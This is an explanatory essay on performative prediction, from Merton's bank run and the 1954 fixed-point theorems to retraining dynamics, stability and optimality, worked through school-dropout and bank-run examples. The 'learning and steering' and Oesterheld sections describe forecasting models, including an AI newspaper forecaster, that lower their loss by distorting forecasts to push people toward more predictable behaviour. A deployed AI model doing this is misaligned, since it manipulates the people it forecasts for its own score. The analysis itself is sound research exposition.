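# Performative prediction and Molinist middle knowledge

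## How a forecast can change what it predicts

A performative prediction is a prediction that causally affects the outcome it is about. For example, when depositors believe a forecast that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and enough withdrawals can break a sound bank. A weather forecast is not performative, because it doesn't affect whether it rains. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that does something instead of describing something, such as "I promise". According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. There it applies to predictive models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict.

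A forecast can be self-fulfilling, helping to make itself true, or self-defeating, helping to make itself false. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an everyday example of each. A video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, so drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

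Neither term implies that a forecast determines the outcome by itself. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on markets where people bet on events such as elections, uses "self-fulfilling" only for a forecast that makes its outcome more likely by changing what people do. When the market price moves, people read the move as a sign of informed consensus and change their behaviour, which shifts the odds of the event. A forecast can also make its outcome less likely in this way. If a candidate's victory looks inevitable, supporters may stay at home while opponents turn out in large numbers.

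### Two routes from forecast to outcome

A forecast can influence people because they hear it and react. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) takes the stock example in philosophy from Roger Buck. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. The growers believe the forecast and use their land for something else, so the glut never arrives, and the price may even rise a little.

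A forecast can also influence people who never see it, when someone with power over their circumstances acts on it. A bank that rates a borrower as risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) studies the inflation forecasts that central-bank staff prepare for policymakers. The policymakers set interest rates partly based on the forecast, and the rates then affect inflation, even if shoppers and employers never read the forecast.

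A forecast about a school pupil can affect the outcome by both routes. Some school districts in the United States use a statistical system to predict each pupil's chance of graduating, and staff give extra help to pupils with poor prospects. A similar system could instead predict a pupil's chance of dropping out. If a teacher tells the pupil that the risk is 80%, the pupil may lose heart, or may start working out of annoyance. If only a counsellor sees the figure, the counsellor may arrange tutoring, and the pupil may graduate without knowing that a forecast prompted it.

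In this case the school wants its forecast to fail. *Social Prediction*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, observes that a working early-warning system should produce self-defeating forecasts, because it exists to trigger help. That makes its accuracy hard to judge. Suppose that half of the pupils with a forecast dropout risk of 80% graduate. Poor forecasts or effective help could explain this result, and the graduation figures alone are not enough to tell which.

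The routes also differ in what a forecaster has to know to allow for the effect. When people react to an announcement, the effect depends on whether they believe it and what they then want to do. When an institution acts on a score, the effect depends first on the institution's rules, which the forecaster may be able to look up or may even have written. Even if the forecaster knows the rules, the pupil's response to the tutor remains uncertain.

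Economists have an older distinction that does not match this one exactly. In a 1954 paper, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani separated private predictions, which have no causal effect, from public predictions, which can alter the course of events. A forecast is private in this sense only if nobody acts on it, so a dropout score in a counsellor's file becomes public once the counsellor acts on it, even if the pupil never sees it.

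### Morgenstern's regress and Merton's bank

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, argued in a 1928 book that this kind of influence ruined economic forecasting altogether. *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014) quotes the book's central claim, that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes trying to outguess Professor Moriarty while Moriarty tries to outguess him. Each guess prompts a counter-guess, and the problem is worse in an economy, where many people are guessing what others will do.

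Morgenstern's argument is a regress. A forecaster publishes a figure, people react, and the figure turns out wrong. The forecaster then works out the reaction in advance and publishes a corrected figure. But people now react to the corrected figure, so it too needs correcting, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought this was a problem for predictions about society in general, but not for forecasts of natural events.

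Twenty years later the American sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite danger, a forecast that would have been false but comes true because people act on it. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton 1948) tells of the Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queues alarm other depositors, and the bank fails. Merton invented the bank and called the story a "parable", but hundreds of real banks had failed the same way. He contrasted the case with astronomy, where predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit.

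For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy begins as a false belief and leads people to act in ways that make it true. In the wider sense used here, a self-fulfilling forecast may have been likely to come true anyway. Merton mentioned the self-defeating counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) records that later writers rediscovered the idea under other names, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect".

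Merton worried most about the evidence that such beliefs produce. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and many other jobs, thousands of Black workers took the work that employers offered during strikes, which the unionists cited as proof. Merton replied that strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared in the industries where unions had begun to admit them. If people have already acted on a forecast, a forecaster who checks only the outcomes will find it confirmed, and the error will show up only when somebody acts differently.

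### A curve across a square

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, formally answered Morgenstern. Simon considered bandwagon effects, where voters shift toward the predicted winner, and underdog effects, where they shift toward the predicted loser. All three asked whether a forecaster who knows how people will react can find a forecast that will still come true once published.

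The reaction can be written as a response function R. If the forecaster issues the forecast p, the outcome is R(p). In the school example p is the forecast chance that a certain pupil drops out, and R(p) is the actual chance once everyone has responded to p. A correct forecast is one that equals the outcome it produces:

p = R(p)

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of R. Morgenstern's claim amounts to saying that R never has one.

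Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's argument as a pencil exercise. The reader draws a square with the forecast, from 0 to 1, along the bottom and the outcome, from 0 to 1, up the side. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The reader then marks the outcome of a forecast of 0 on the left edge and the outcome of a forecast of 1 on the right edge, and joins the two marks without lifting the pencil or leaving the square. The line starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must touch the diagonal at some point, and the forecast at that point is correct.

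The difference R(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the intermediate value theorem guarantees that the difference equals 0 for some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to several forecasts at once. A school with only a few tutors would need this extension, because a higher score for one pupil can take a tutor away from another, so each pupil's outcome depends on everybody's forecast.

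Take a school that gives more help the higher the forecast risk, with this result for one pupil:

R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

With a forecast of 0, the pupil gets no help and has an 80% chance of dropping out. With a forecast of 1, the pupil gets all the help the school can give, and the chance falls to 20%. A forecaster who reports the unaided risk of 80% will be badly wrong, because the help that follows lowers the risk to 32%. A correct forecast p must equal the risk that results from it, so p = 0.8 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5, or 50%.

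That figure is correct but easy to misread. It is the pupil's risk once the forecast has been made and acted on. If the pupil were left alone, the risk would be 80%. A correct forecast also isn't necessarily the one that serves the pupil best. Here, a false forecast of 100% would bring more help and leave a risk of only 20%.

The forecaster could also find the answer by repeated correction. After publishing 80% and observing 32%, the forecaster publishes 32%, observes about 61%, publishes that, and so on. Each error is 60% the size of the one before, so the figures converge on 50%. Buck thought this was the way out of the regress, since the forecaster eventually catches up with the public if the corrections converge. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that Buck had misunderstood their theorem, which does not rely on a converging series of corrected forecasts.

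Suppose instead that the school gives the pupil no help below a forecast of 40% and full help above 60%, with help rising evenly in between, so that the risk falls from 80% to 20% across that range. The correct forecast is again 50%. But a forecaster who starts at 51% and publishes each outcome as the next forecast will move to 47%, 59%, 23% and 80%, then alternate between 20% and 80% forever. Someone who knows R can solve the equation and publish 50% at once, while someone who only adjusts the forecast to match the last outcome would conclude that Morgenstern was right.

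### When no forecast is correct

The argument needs a curve without jumps, but institutions often act on thresholds, and a threshold can create a jump. Suppose the school enrols a pupil in a support programme only if the forecast risk of dropout is 50% or more, and that the pupil's actual risk is 20% with the programme and 80% without it. A forecast of 49% then leads to a risk of 80%, and a forecast of 50% leads to a risk of 20%. The curve jumps over the diagonal at 50% without meeting it, so whatever the system reports about this pupil will be wrong by at least 30 percentage points, however much the forecaster knows.

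The school's rule causes the problem, and the school could change it. A correct forecast would exist again if the school phased in the help over a band of scores, as in the variation above, or held a lottery in which the chance of a place rose steadily with the score for pupils near the threshold.

Scholars disagree about how often real reactions jump. Harel accepts the logic of the 1954 theorem but argues that its assumptions often fail, and collects the objections of earlier critics. In an election with ten voters and two candidates, a candidate's share can take only eleven values, so a forecast of 62.4% cannot come true. Newspapers round their poll figures, and readers respond to the rounded number. Shops charge $39.99 because many customers balk at $40, which suggests that demand drops suddenly at the round figure. One critic, Richard Henshel, suggested that the theorem might be valid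 but apply to no real cases.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. Graininess matters little in an electorate of ten million, where the possible vote shares lie so close together that a forecast can come within a single vote of the result, and nobody would call that a failed prediction. It also matters little where the outcome is itself a probability, such as a pupil's chance of dropping out, since a probability can take any value from 0 to 1. Large jumps in behaviour, such as the one at the school's threshold, are a more serious problem. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved markets a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

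Harel adds a case in which a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will strike the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. The announcement spurs an engineer to invent one that can. If the invention is truly new, no one could have written down R for that forecast from what was known beforehand. This is a limit on prediction in general, since people can also invent things without a forecast to prompt them, but an alarming forecast may lead to an invention that would otherwise have been very unlikely.

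Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that finding a correct forecast, where one exists, requires knowing R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has a different correct forecast. In the school example, if counsellors trust the system half as much and give half the help, the response becomes R(p) = 0.8 − 0.3p, and the correct forecast rises from 50% to about 62%. A forecaster who misjudges the counsellors' trust will therefore publish the wrong number, even with a perfect understanding of the pupils.

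Uncertainty about how strongly a policymaker will react to a forecast can also make it best to issue a biased one. In the model of Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, inflation is the sum of an underlying state of the economy, the policymaker's action and a random error. If the forecaster knows exactly how strongly the policymaker will react, the best forecast allows for the reaction in full and is right on average. If the strength is uncertain, a forecast that provokes a large reaction also makes inflation harder to predict. A forecaster who wants the smallest average squared error will then tone down the forecast, accepting some bias to make the errors less variable. This may help explain the inflation forecasts by staff of the US Federal Reserve, which erred in one direction for years at a stretch and later in the other. Economists usually treat such a pattern as a sign that the forecaster is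 irrational or fears errors on one side more than on the other. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu suggest that feedback is another possible cause.

### When several forecasts are correct

Reversing the jump creates a different difficulty, because more than one forecast can then be correct. If a bank has a 10% chance of a run after any forecast below 50% and a 90% chance after any forecast of 50% or more, forecasts of 10% and 90% are both correct.

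Jumps are not essential to this. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank, while readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run responds smoothly:

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

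R(p) = p whenever one of the three brackets is zero, so the correct forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. For forecasts between 10% and 60%, the resulting chance of a run is slightly lower than the forecast. A forecast of 30%, for example, leads to a 24.6% chance. Between 60% and 90% the chance is slightly higher than the forecast, so a forecast of 70% leads to 71.8%. If a newspaper kept replacing its forecast with the resulting chance of a run, the forecast would drift towards 10% if it started anywhere below 60%, and towards 90% if it started anywhere above. Models can drift in much the same way when firms retrain them on behaviour the models caused.

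Several correct forecasts can exist only where people respond strongly enough to the forecast. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is exactly one correct forecast if a change in the forecast always moves the outcome by at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of that change. The first school meets this condition with a fraction of 0.6. The bank-run curve does not meet it around the middle, where an extra point on the forecast adds more than a point to the chance of a run, because each nervous depositor has reason to fear that others will withdraw their money.

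Oesterheld and colleagues consider a forecast honest if it is correct, since readers can draw no useful conclusion from a published probability that may be far from the real one. By that standard, the newspaper can print either 10% or 90%. The risk to the bank's depositors differs ninefold between the two, but accuracy gives no reason to prefer either figure. The choice must depend on something else, such as habit, the starting point, how the system was trained or a deliberate preference for solvent banks. Oesterheld and colleagues would like a very capable forecasting system to ignore its own influence altogether or, failing that, to choose good fixed points over bad ones.

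Economists met the same difficulty when they built on the 1954 work. John Muth used it in 1961 to develop rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts agree with the economic model's own predictions. By the 1980s others were studying "sunspot" equilibria, in which an economy has several self-consistent outcomes and an irrelevant signal can determine which one occurs. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes, with some irony, that both Modigliani and Simon thought poorly of rational expectations. It also stresses that their theorems were modest, showing only that accurate prediction was possible despite people's reactions.

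A forecaster in any of these cases needs to know what people would do after each forecast it might issue, and it usually learns this from people its earlier forecasts have already affected. The school's records, for example, describe pupils whom counsellors helped or passed over because of past scores. Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, held that God's knowledge of what people would do is not shaped by earlier decisions in this way. According to Molina, God knows what every free creature would do in any circumstances before deciding which creatures to make or where to put them, so this "middle knowledge" does not depend on any of God's decisions.

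## Models that are retrained on the behaviour they cause

An institution without such knowledge has to learn from its records. When its model's errors grow, it usually fits a new model to the latest records, and the new model then changes people's behaviour too. In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt asked when this cycle settles down and whether the resulting model is any good.

### The distribution map

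The response function R gives one outcome for one forecast. A predictive model makes forecasts for many people at once, using features such as grades and attendance. People may change their features in response, as well as their outcomes. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a child's success.

Perdomo and colleagues model such cases with a distribution map, D. For a model with parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts), D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that people generate once an institution deploys that model. In effect, the map lists how a population would respond to every possible model. The institution doesn't have this list and can only observe the entry for a model it deploys. The basic framework also assumes that the population has no memory, so a given model always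 produces the same distribution, whatever was deployed before it.

The map's sensitivity, ε, measures how strongly people react. A map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and φ,

W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖

On the right, ‖θ − φ‖ is the distance between the two sets of parameters. On the left, W is the earth mover's distance between the two distributions. If each distribution were a heap of soil, W would be the least work (amount moved times distance) needed to turn one heap into the other. When ε is 0, nobody reacts to the model and ordinary machine learning applies.

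The school example fits this framework if the model is a single forecast θ for a group of similar pupils. The outcome y is 1 for a pupil who drops out and 0 for one who graduates. If the response is R(θ) = 0.8 − 0.6θ, raising the forecast by ten percentage points lowers the dropout rate by six percentage points, so ε is 0.6.

Training needs a loss, a measure of how bad a forecast was, such as the squared error (y − θ)². Let Risk(θ, Q) be the average loss of model θ on data from a distribution Q. What matters to an institution is the loss after deployment, which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk:

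PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Here θ appears twice, because the model both makes the forecasts and shapes the data that test them. This gives two different senses in which a model can be the best. A model θ is performatively stable if no other model fits the data from its own deployment better, so that for every alternative θ′

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ))

It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better after a deployment of its own:

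Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′))

An institution that refits a stable model to new data gets the same model back. In the school example, the forecast with the lowest squared error is the share of pupils who drop out, so a forecast is stable exactly when it is correct. With richer data, a model that ignores attendance can be stable because no other model that ignores attendance does better, and still be badly wrong about truants.

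### Why retraining can converge

Let G(θ) be the model that best fits the data D(θ). Retraining replaces θ with G(θ), then G(θ) with G(G(θ)), and so on. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a unique stable model under three conditions. First, the loss must be γ-strongly convex, which means that its graph against the parameters curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ. Second, the loss must be β-smooth in the data, which means that moving a data point changes the slope of that graph by at most β times the distance moved. Third, people must react weakly enough to the model that ε is less than γ/β.

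The proof compares the bowls for two sets of data. G(φ) lies at the bottom of the bowl for the data that φ produced, where the slope is zero. Now swap in the data that θ produces. The data move by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, so the slope at G(φ) changes by at most β times that amount. But in a strongly convex bowl the slope at any point is at least γ times the distance to the bottom. The new bottom, G(θ), therefore cannot be far away:

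‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is then exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

For squared error in the school, γ and β are both 2 and cancel, so the factor is ε, or 0.6. This is why the school's repeated corrections, which ran 0.8, 0.32, 0.608, 0.435, settled at 0.5. It takes seven rounds to come within one percentage point of 0.5, and each round may last a year or more because the school has to see who drops out before it can retrain.

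Instead of refitting the whole model every time, the institution can adjust it slightly after each new record. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work showing that this method also converges when ε is below γ/β, provided that the adjustments shrink over time. If deployment is expensive, the institution can instead collect many records between releases, which requires fewer deployments but more data in total.

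### When retraining goes wrong

Suppose that the school's help is more powerful, with this result:

R(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p

The correct forecast is still 50%, and a model that gives it would be stable, but ε is now 1.2, so retraining moves away from it. Starting at 0.6, the forecasts run 0.38, 0.644, 0.327, each 20% further from 0.5 than the last. The formula makes sense only for forecasts between about 8% and 92%, since a risk cannot exceed 1 or fall below 0. If the actual risk stays at 0 or 1 outside that range, the school ends up forecasting that everyone will drop out, then that nobody will, and so on forever.

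Retraining can also fail if either of the other two conditions isn't met. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl. The model is a number between −1 and 1, and the best fit lies at one end of the range. Any reaction, however weak, sends the best fit to the opposite end, so retraining jumps between −1 and 1 unless it starts at exactly 0. If the loss isn't smooth in the data, a slight change in behaviour can move the best fit a long way.

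An institution chooses its own loss, so it could try to force convergence by increasing the loss's curvature, commonly by adding a penalty for large parameters. In the school with strong help, adding 0.5θ² to the loss lowers the factor from 1.2 to 0.8, and retraining converges. But the forecast it converges to is about 41%, and with that forecast about 61% of pupils drop out. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that extra penalties of this kind can remove the meaningful equilibria.

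They also asked whether a better method than retraining could find the stable model when εβ/γ is above 1. Even with a quadratic loss, people who respond linearly, and a factor only slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is in the worst case as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, which they consider unlikely to have an efficient algorithm. They proved separately that any method that learns by fitting models to the resulting data will sometimes need exponentially many fits. The difficulty comes from having many parameters. A school with one number to choose can publish a forecast, see whether the outcome is higher or lower, and move in that direction by smaller and smaller steps.

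Thresholds cause a more basic problem. They make D jump, so no value of ε is large enough to satisfy the sensitivity condition. In the school that gives support only to pupils with a forecast of 50% or more, no single forecast is stable, and retraining alternates between 20% and 80%. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps rule out the standard guarantees in medicine and education, where professionals often act on cutoffs.

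In their solution, the institution retrains on all the data collected so far, not only on the latest round, and then makes its forecasts by picking at random among the models it has deployed. Pooling the data alone helps a great deal. In the school with strong help, where ordinary retraining moved ever further from 50%, pooled retraining gives forecasts of 0.6, 0.38, 0.512, 0.503 and 0.501. Each new round carries less weight in the pool, so the forecast stops overshooting.

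Farina and Perdomo proved a much more general result, which holds without any assumption about how people respond. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average loss over time ends up no higher than that of the best single model in hindsight. If an institution picks at random among the successive models from any such algorithm, the mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. Ordinary gradient descent, the method behind most machine learning, has no regret when the loss is convex.

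A model that is stable in this sense can still be very inaccurate. Suppose the school with the cutoff gives half its pupils a forecast of 49% and the other half 50%, and that 80% of the first group drop out but only 20% of the second. Half of all the pupils drop out, so the best single forecast for the pooled records is 50%. The school therefore has almost nothing to gain from retraining, even though each forecast differs by about 30 percentage points from the dropout rate of the pupils who received it.

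Mixtures also used to require many deployments, which are often scarcer than data. A large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. A second paper by Farina and Perdomo, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), reduced the number of deployments to roughly d log(1/δ), where d is the number of parameters and δ is the tolerated gap from exact stability. Halving the gap now adds a fixed number of deployments instead of multiplying them. The paper also proves that no method can do much better when δ is small. If the original conditions hold, even with εβ/γ exactly 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model.

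The remaining weak point is the assumption that the loss is convex. Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex loss for which every mixture is far from stable, and a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem in some cases by defining the distribution map on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. Two networks with very different parameters may make the same predictions, and pupils and counsellors react only to the predictions. With this stronger assumption about how people react, retraining can converge even if the loss is not convex in the parameters.

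### How a stable model can be a poor one

Consider a school where a high score does harm, because teachers give up on pupils who seem likely to leave:

R(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Here ε is 0.8, so retraining converges, and the stable forecast it reaches is 50%. Half the pupils then drop out, as forecast, and the average squared error is 0.25, which is the highest performative risk of any forecast. If the school had forecast 0%, only 10% would have dropped out, and the average squared error would have been 0.1. If it had forecast 100%, 90% would have dropped out, and the error would also have been 0.1.

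The school could not discover this from its records, because they cover only pupils whose teachers saw a forecast of 50%, and for those pupils 50% is the best possible forecast. An analyst who tested a forecast of 0% on the same records would reject it, because its average error would be 0.5, twice that of the 50% forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. In Merton's example, too, the unionists' evidence came from workers whom the unions had already shut out.

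Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable models are close to optimal ones when people react weakly. If L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. In the school, L is 1 and γ is 2, so the limit is ε. If ε were 0.05, the stable and optimal forecasts could differ by at most five percentage points. In the school where teachers give up on pupils, ε is 0.8, and a limit of 0.8 excludes very little because forecasts range from 0 to 1. The condition that makes retraining converge therefore doesn't guarantee a good result. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work, including Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), with examples in which stable models even maximise the performative risk.

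### Learning and steering

An institution can reach a low performative risk by forecasting existing behaviour well, or by moving people towards behaviour that is easier to forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these with a line of algebra. Let φ be the current model and θ a possible replacement. Adding and subtracting the risk of θ on the current data gives

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

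The term before the brackets is the risk θ would have if people went on behaving as they do now. Reducing this term is called learning, and it is all that conventional machine learning tries to do. The bracketed term is the change in risk that comes from people reacting to the new model, and making it negative is called steering.

In the school where teachers give up on pupils, let φ be the stable forecast of 50% and θ a forecast of 100%. On existing behaviour, θ has a risk of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for φ, so it looks like a serious mistake. Once teachers react, the risk falls by 0.4 to 0.1. All of the improvement comes from steering, which raises the dropout rate from 50% to 90%. A forecast of 0% has the same two terms but cuts the dropout rate to 10%, so performative risk gives the school no reason to prefer one forecast to the other.

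Optimal models can also give forecasts that are wrong even after their own effects are taken into account. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of heads depends on an observable feature and rises slightly when the forecast does. With one choice of numbers, the stable model correctly forecasts a 75% chance of heads for one value of the feature. The optimal model forecasts 83%, and the actual chance is then 77%. The exaggeration makes the forecast less accurate, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which slightly outweighs the error.

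Helpful institutions face a similar temptation in the opposite direction. When counsellors trust the school's forecasts only half as much, the response is R(p) = 0.8 − 0.3p. The stable forecast is then about 61.5%, while the optimal forecast is about 59.4%. By understating the risk, the school gives slightly less help, so slightly more pupils drop out and outcomes become a little easier to predict. This adds less than one dropout per hundred pupils. If the counsellors trusted the forecasts fully, there would be no extra dropouts, because the correct forecast of 50% would also be the optimal one. A firm with no performative power cannot shift people's behaviour, so it can improve its forecasts only by learning to predict that behaviour better.

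### Searching for the optimum

An institution can check that a model is stable using only the data from that model's deployment, by refitting and seeing whether another model does better on those data. To check that the model is optimal, it would need to know how people would respond to every other model, and the current data generally don't show this. Someone has to deploy other models to find out, which in the school means giving pupils forecasts that may harm them.

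One approach is to deploy slight variations on the current model and move in whichever direction lowers the performative risk. This can lead to a poor result if the risk has several low points. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the risk may not be bowl-shaped even when the loss is and people react weakly enough for retraining to converge. In the school where teachers give up on pupils, a search that starts at 50% could end at either 0% or 100%, depending on which variation it tried.

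A more careful approach borrows from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler who must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to balance playing the best machine so far against trying others that might be better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues from 2022 that exploits an advantage over the gambler. A gambler learns only how much the chosen machine paid. An institution observes the whole distribution of behaviour after a deployment, so it can calculate how any other model would have done on the same data. It remains uncertain only about how people would react to the change of model, and the sensitivity puts a limit on that. If the institution has deployed θ, then for any untried model θ′

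PR(θ′) ≥ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) − Lε‖θ′ − θ‖

If the right-hand side is higher than the risk of a model the institution has already tried, the institution can rule out θ′ without deploying it.

Suppose that the school with half-trusting counsellors has deployed its stable forecast of 61.5%, with an average squared error of 0.237, and knows that ε is at most 0.3. On the existing records, a forecast of 95% would have an error of 0.349. The two forecasts differ by about 0.33, so people's reactions could lower that error by at most 0.1, which would still leave it above 0.237. The same calculation rules out every forecast above about 92% or below about 32%, so the school can reject them all without telling any counsellor that a pupil is almost certain to fail.

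The savings depend on a trustworthy limit on ε, and they shrink quickly as models grow. Jagadeesan and colleagues measure the cost of exploration by the regret, the total excess of the deployed models' performative risk over that of the optimal model. After T deployments, ignoring logarithmic factors, it is at most on the order of

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) (Lε)^(d/(d+2))

where d is a measure of the problem's dimension that is never more than the number of parameters. When ε is 0, only the √T remains, which comes from having limited data. When people do react and d is 10, the guaranteed average regret per deployment falls so slowly that a thousand times as many deployments would cut it by less than half.

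An institution can avoid much of this exploration by assuming a formula for how people respond and estimating its parameters. A wrong formula introduces an error that more data will not remove, though with little data it may still beat the bandit method. In September 2026 Farina and Perdomo described methods for finding optimal models as relatively scarce, and noted that all known ones make significant simplifying assumptions about the distribution map. Methods for finding stable models no longer need such assumptions. An institution can therefore now make a model consistent with the model's own effects far more easily than it can find out whether a different model would have had better effects.

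### Memory, trust and rival forecasters

Real people do have memories. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a music service, where a listener's tastes depend on years of recommendations and not only on the latest playlist. Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj modelled this in 2022 by letting behaviour move only part of the way towards its eventual response in each round:

D_t = (1 − α)D_{t−1} + αD(θ_t)

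The fraction α, between 0 and 1, is the speed of the response. A slow response can make retraining safer. If α is 0.25 in the school with strong help, and both the forecast and the dropout rate start at 60%, the forecasts run 0.6, 0.545, 0.520 and 0.509 and converge, whereas with an immediate response they would diverge. But a slow response also hides the model's influence. If the school kept its forecast at 60%, the dropout rate would eventually fall to 38%, but after one round it would still be 54.5%, so an evaluation then would measure only a quarter of the effect.

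Behaviour may also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a recession. Farina and Perdomo extended their result on random mixtures to cover any dependence on past models. Behaviour may then never settle, so they guarantee only that, over a long period, no single fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that actually arose. Because that comparison takes the data as given, it doesn't show whether a different series of models would have led to better outcomes.

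People's trust in forecasts can also change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention work by António Góis and colleagues on people who react less to forecasts after earlier ones prove inaccurate. If the school's system first forecasts a dropout rate of 80% and the actual rate is 32%, counsellors may conclude that the system is unreliable. If their trust then falls by half, the stable forecast and the dropout rate both rise from 50% to about 61.5%. Retraining converges faster because people react less, but more pupils drop out. A theory that ignores how past forecasts affect people's reactions cannot represent this lasting harm from early errors.

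Several forecasters may also act on the same people, as when competing navigation apps send drivers onto the same roads. Adhyyan Narang and colleagues proved in 2023 that simultaneous retraining converges if the square root of the sum of the squares of the forecasters' individual factors, εβ/γ, is below 1. Two forecasters with factors of 0.6 meet this condition (0.85), but three do not (1.04), though each would converge alone. Farina and Perdomo showed that random mixtures avoid this limit as well. However many forecasters there are, if each uses a no-regret algorithm, none could have noticeably lowered its average loss on the resulting data by switching to another fixed model.

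### From a pilot to the whole population

Much of this theory assumes that the institution can observe everyone or draw fresh samples from the population after each deployment, but institutions often test a model on a small pilot group first. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model will work on a whole population when the pilot group, the population or both may react to it. For example, a job centre in Bavaria might use a model to find people at high risk of long-term unemployment and offer them training. The model's developers would then want to know how it would perform across Germany.

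In the worst case, the pilot group behaves as forecast, so the model seems accurate and retraining reinforces it, while the population does the opposite. For example, a navigation company's test drivers in San Francisco might follow its forecasts, while drivers around the Bay Area do the reverse once the app is released. Rodemann and colleagues derive upper limits on the resulting error without assuming a particular form of reaction, but they assume that reactions are continuous, which excludes sharp jumps at cutoffs.

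Their limits grow with m/n, where n is the size of the pilot group and m is the largest number of its members whose data change in one round. Repeated retraining on the same group can make the limits grow exponentially if the reactions are strong. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. The more people a job centre helps in the pilot, the less it can learn from its data about people elsewhere.

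German administrative records illustrate the trade-off. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or about 3%, had at least one recorded feature change within 14 days. With 95% confidence, a retrained model's error on the original population would exceed its error on these 60,147 people by at most 0.3 in logistic loss, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities. Only 0.01 of that comes from the limited sample size, and the other 0.29 comes from the 3% whose data changed. This is a weak guarantee, since a model that gave everyone a 50% chance of staying unemployed would have a logistic loss of only 0.69. The records contain no forecasts, so the calculation in effect treats every change as a reaction to one.

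In a partly simulated test on another 41,585 people, Rodemann and colleagues assigned between 1% and 50% of them to training and assumed that everyone who received it found a job. The upper limit on the error rose as more people received training, but this does not show that the actual error rose.

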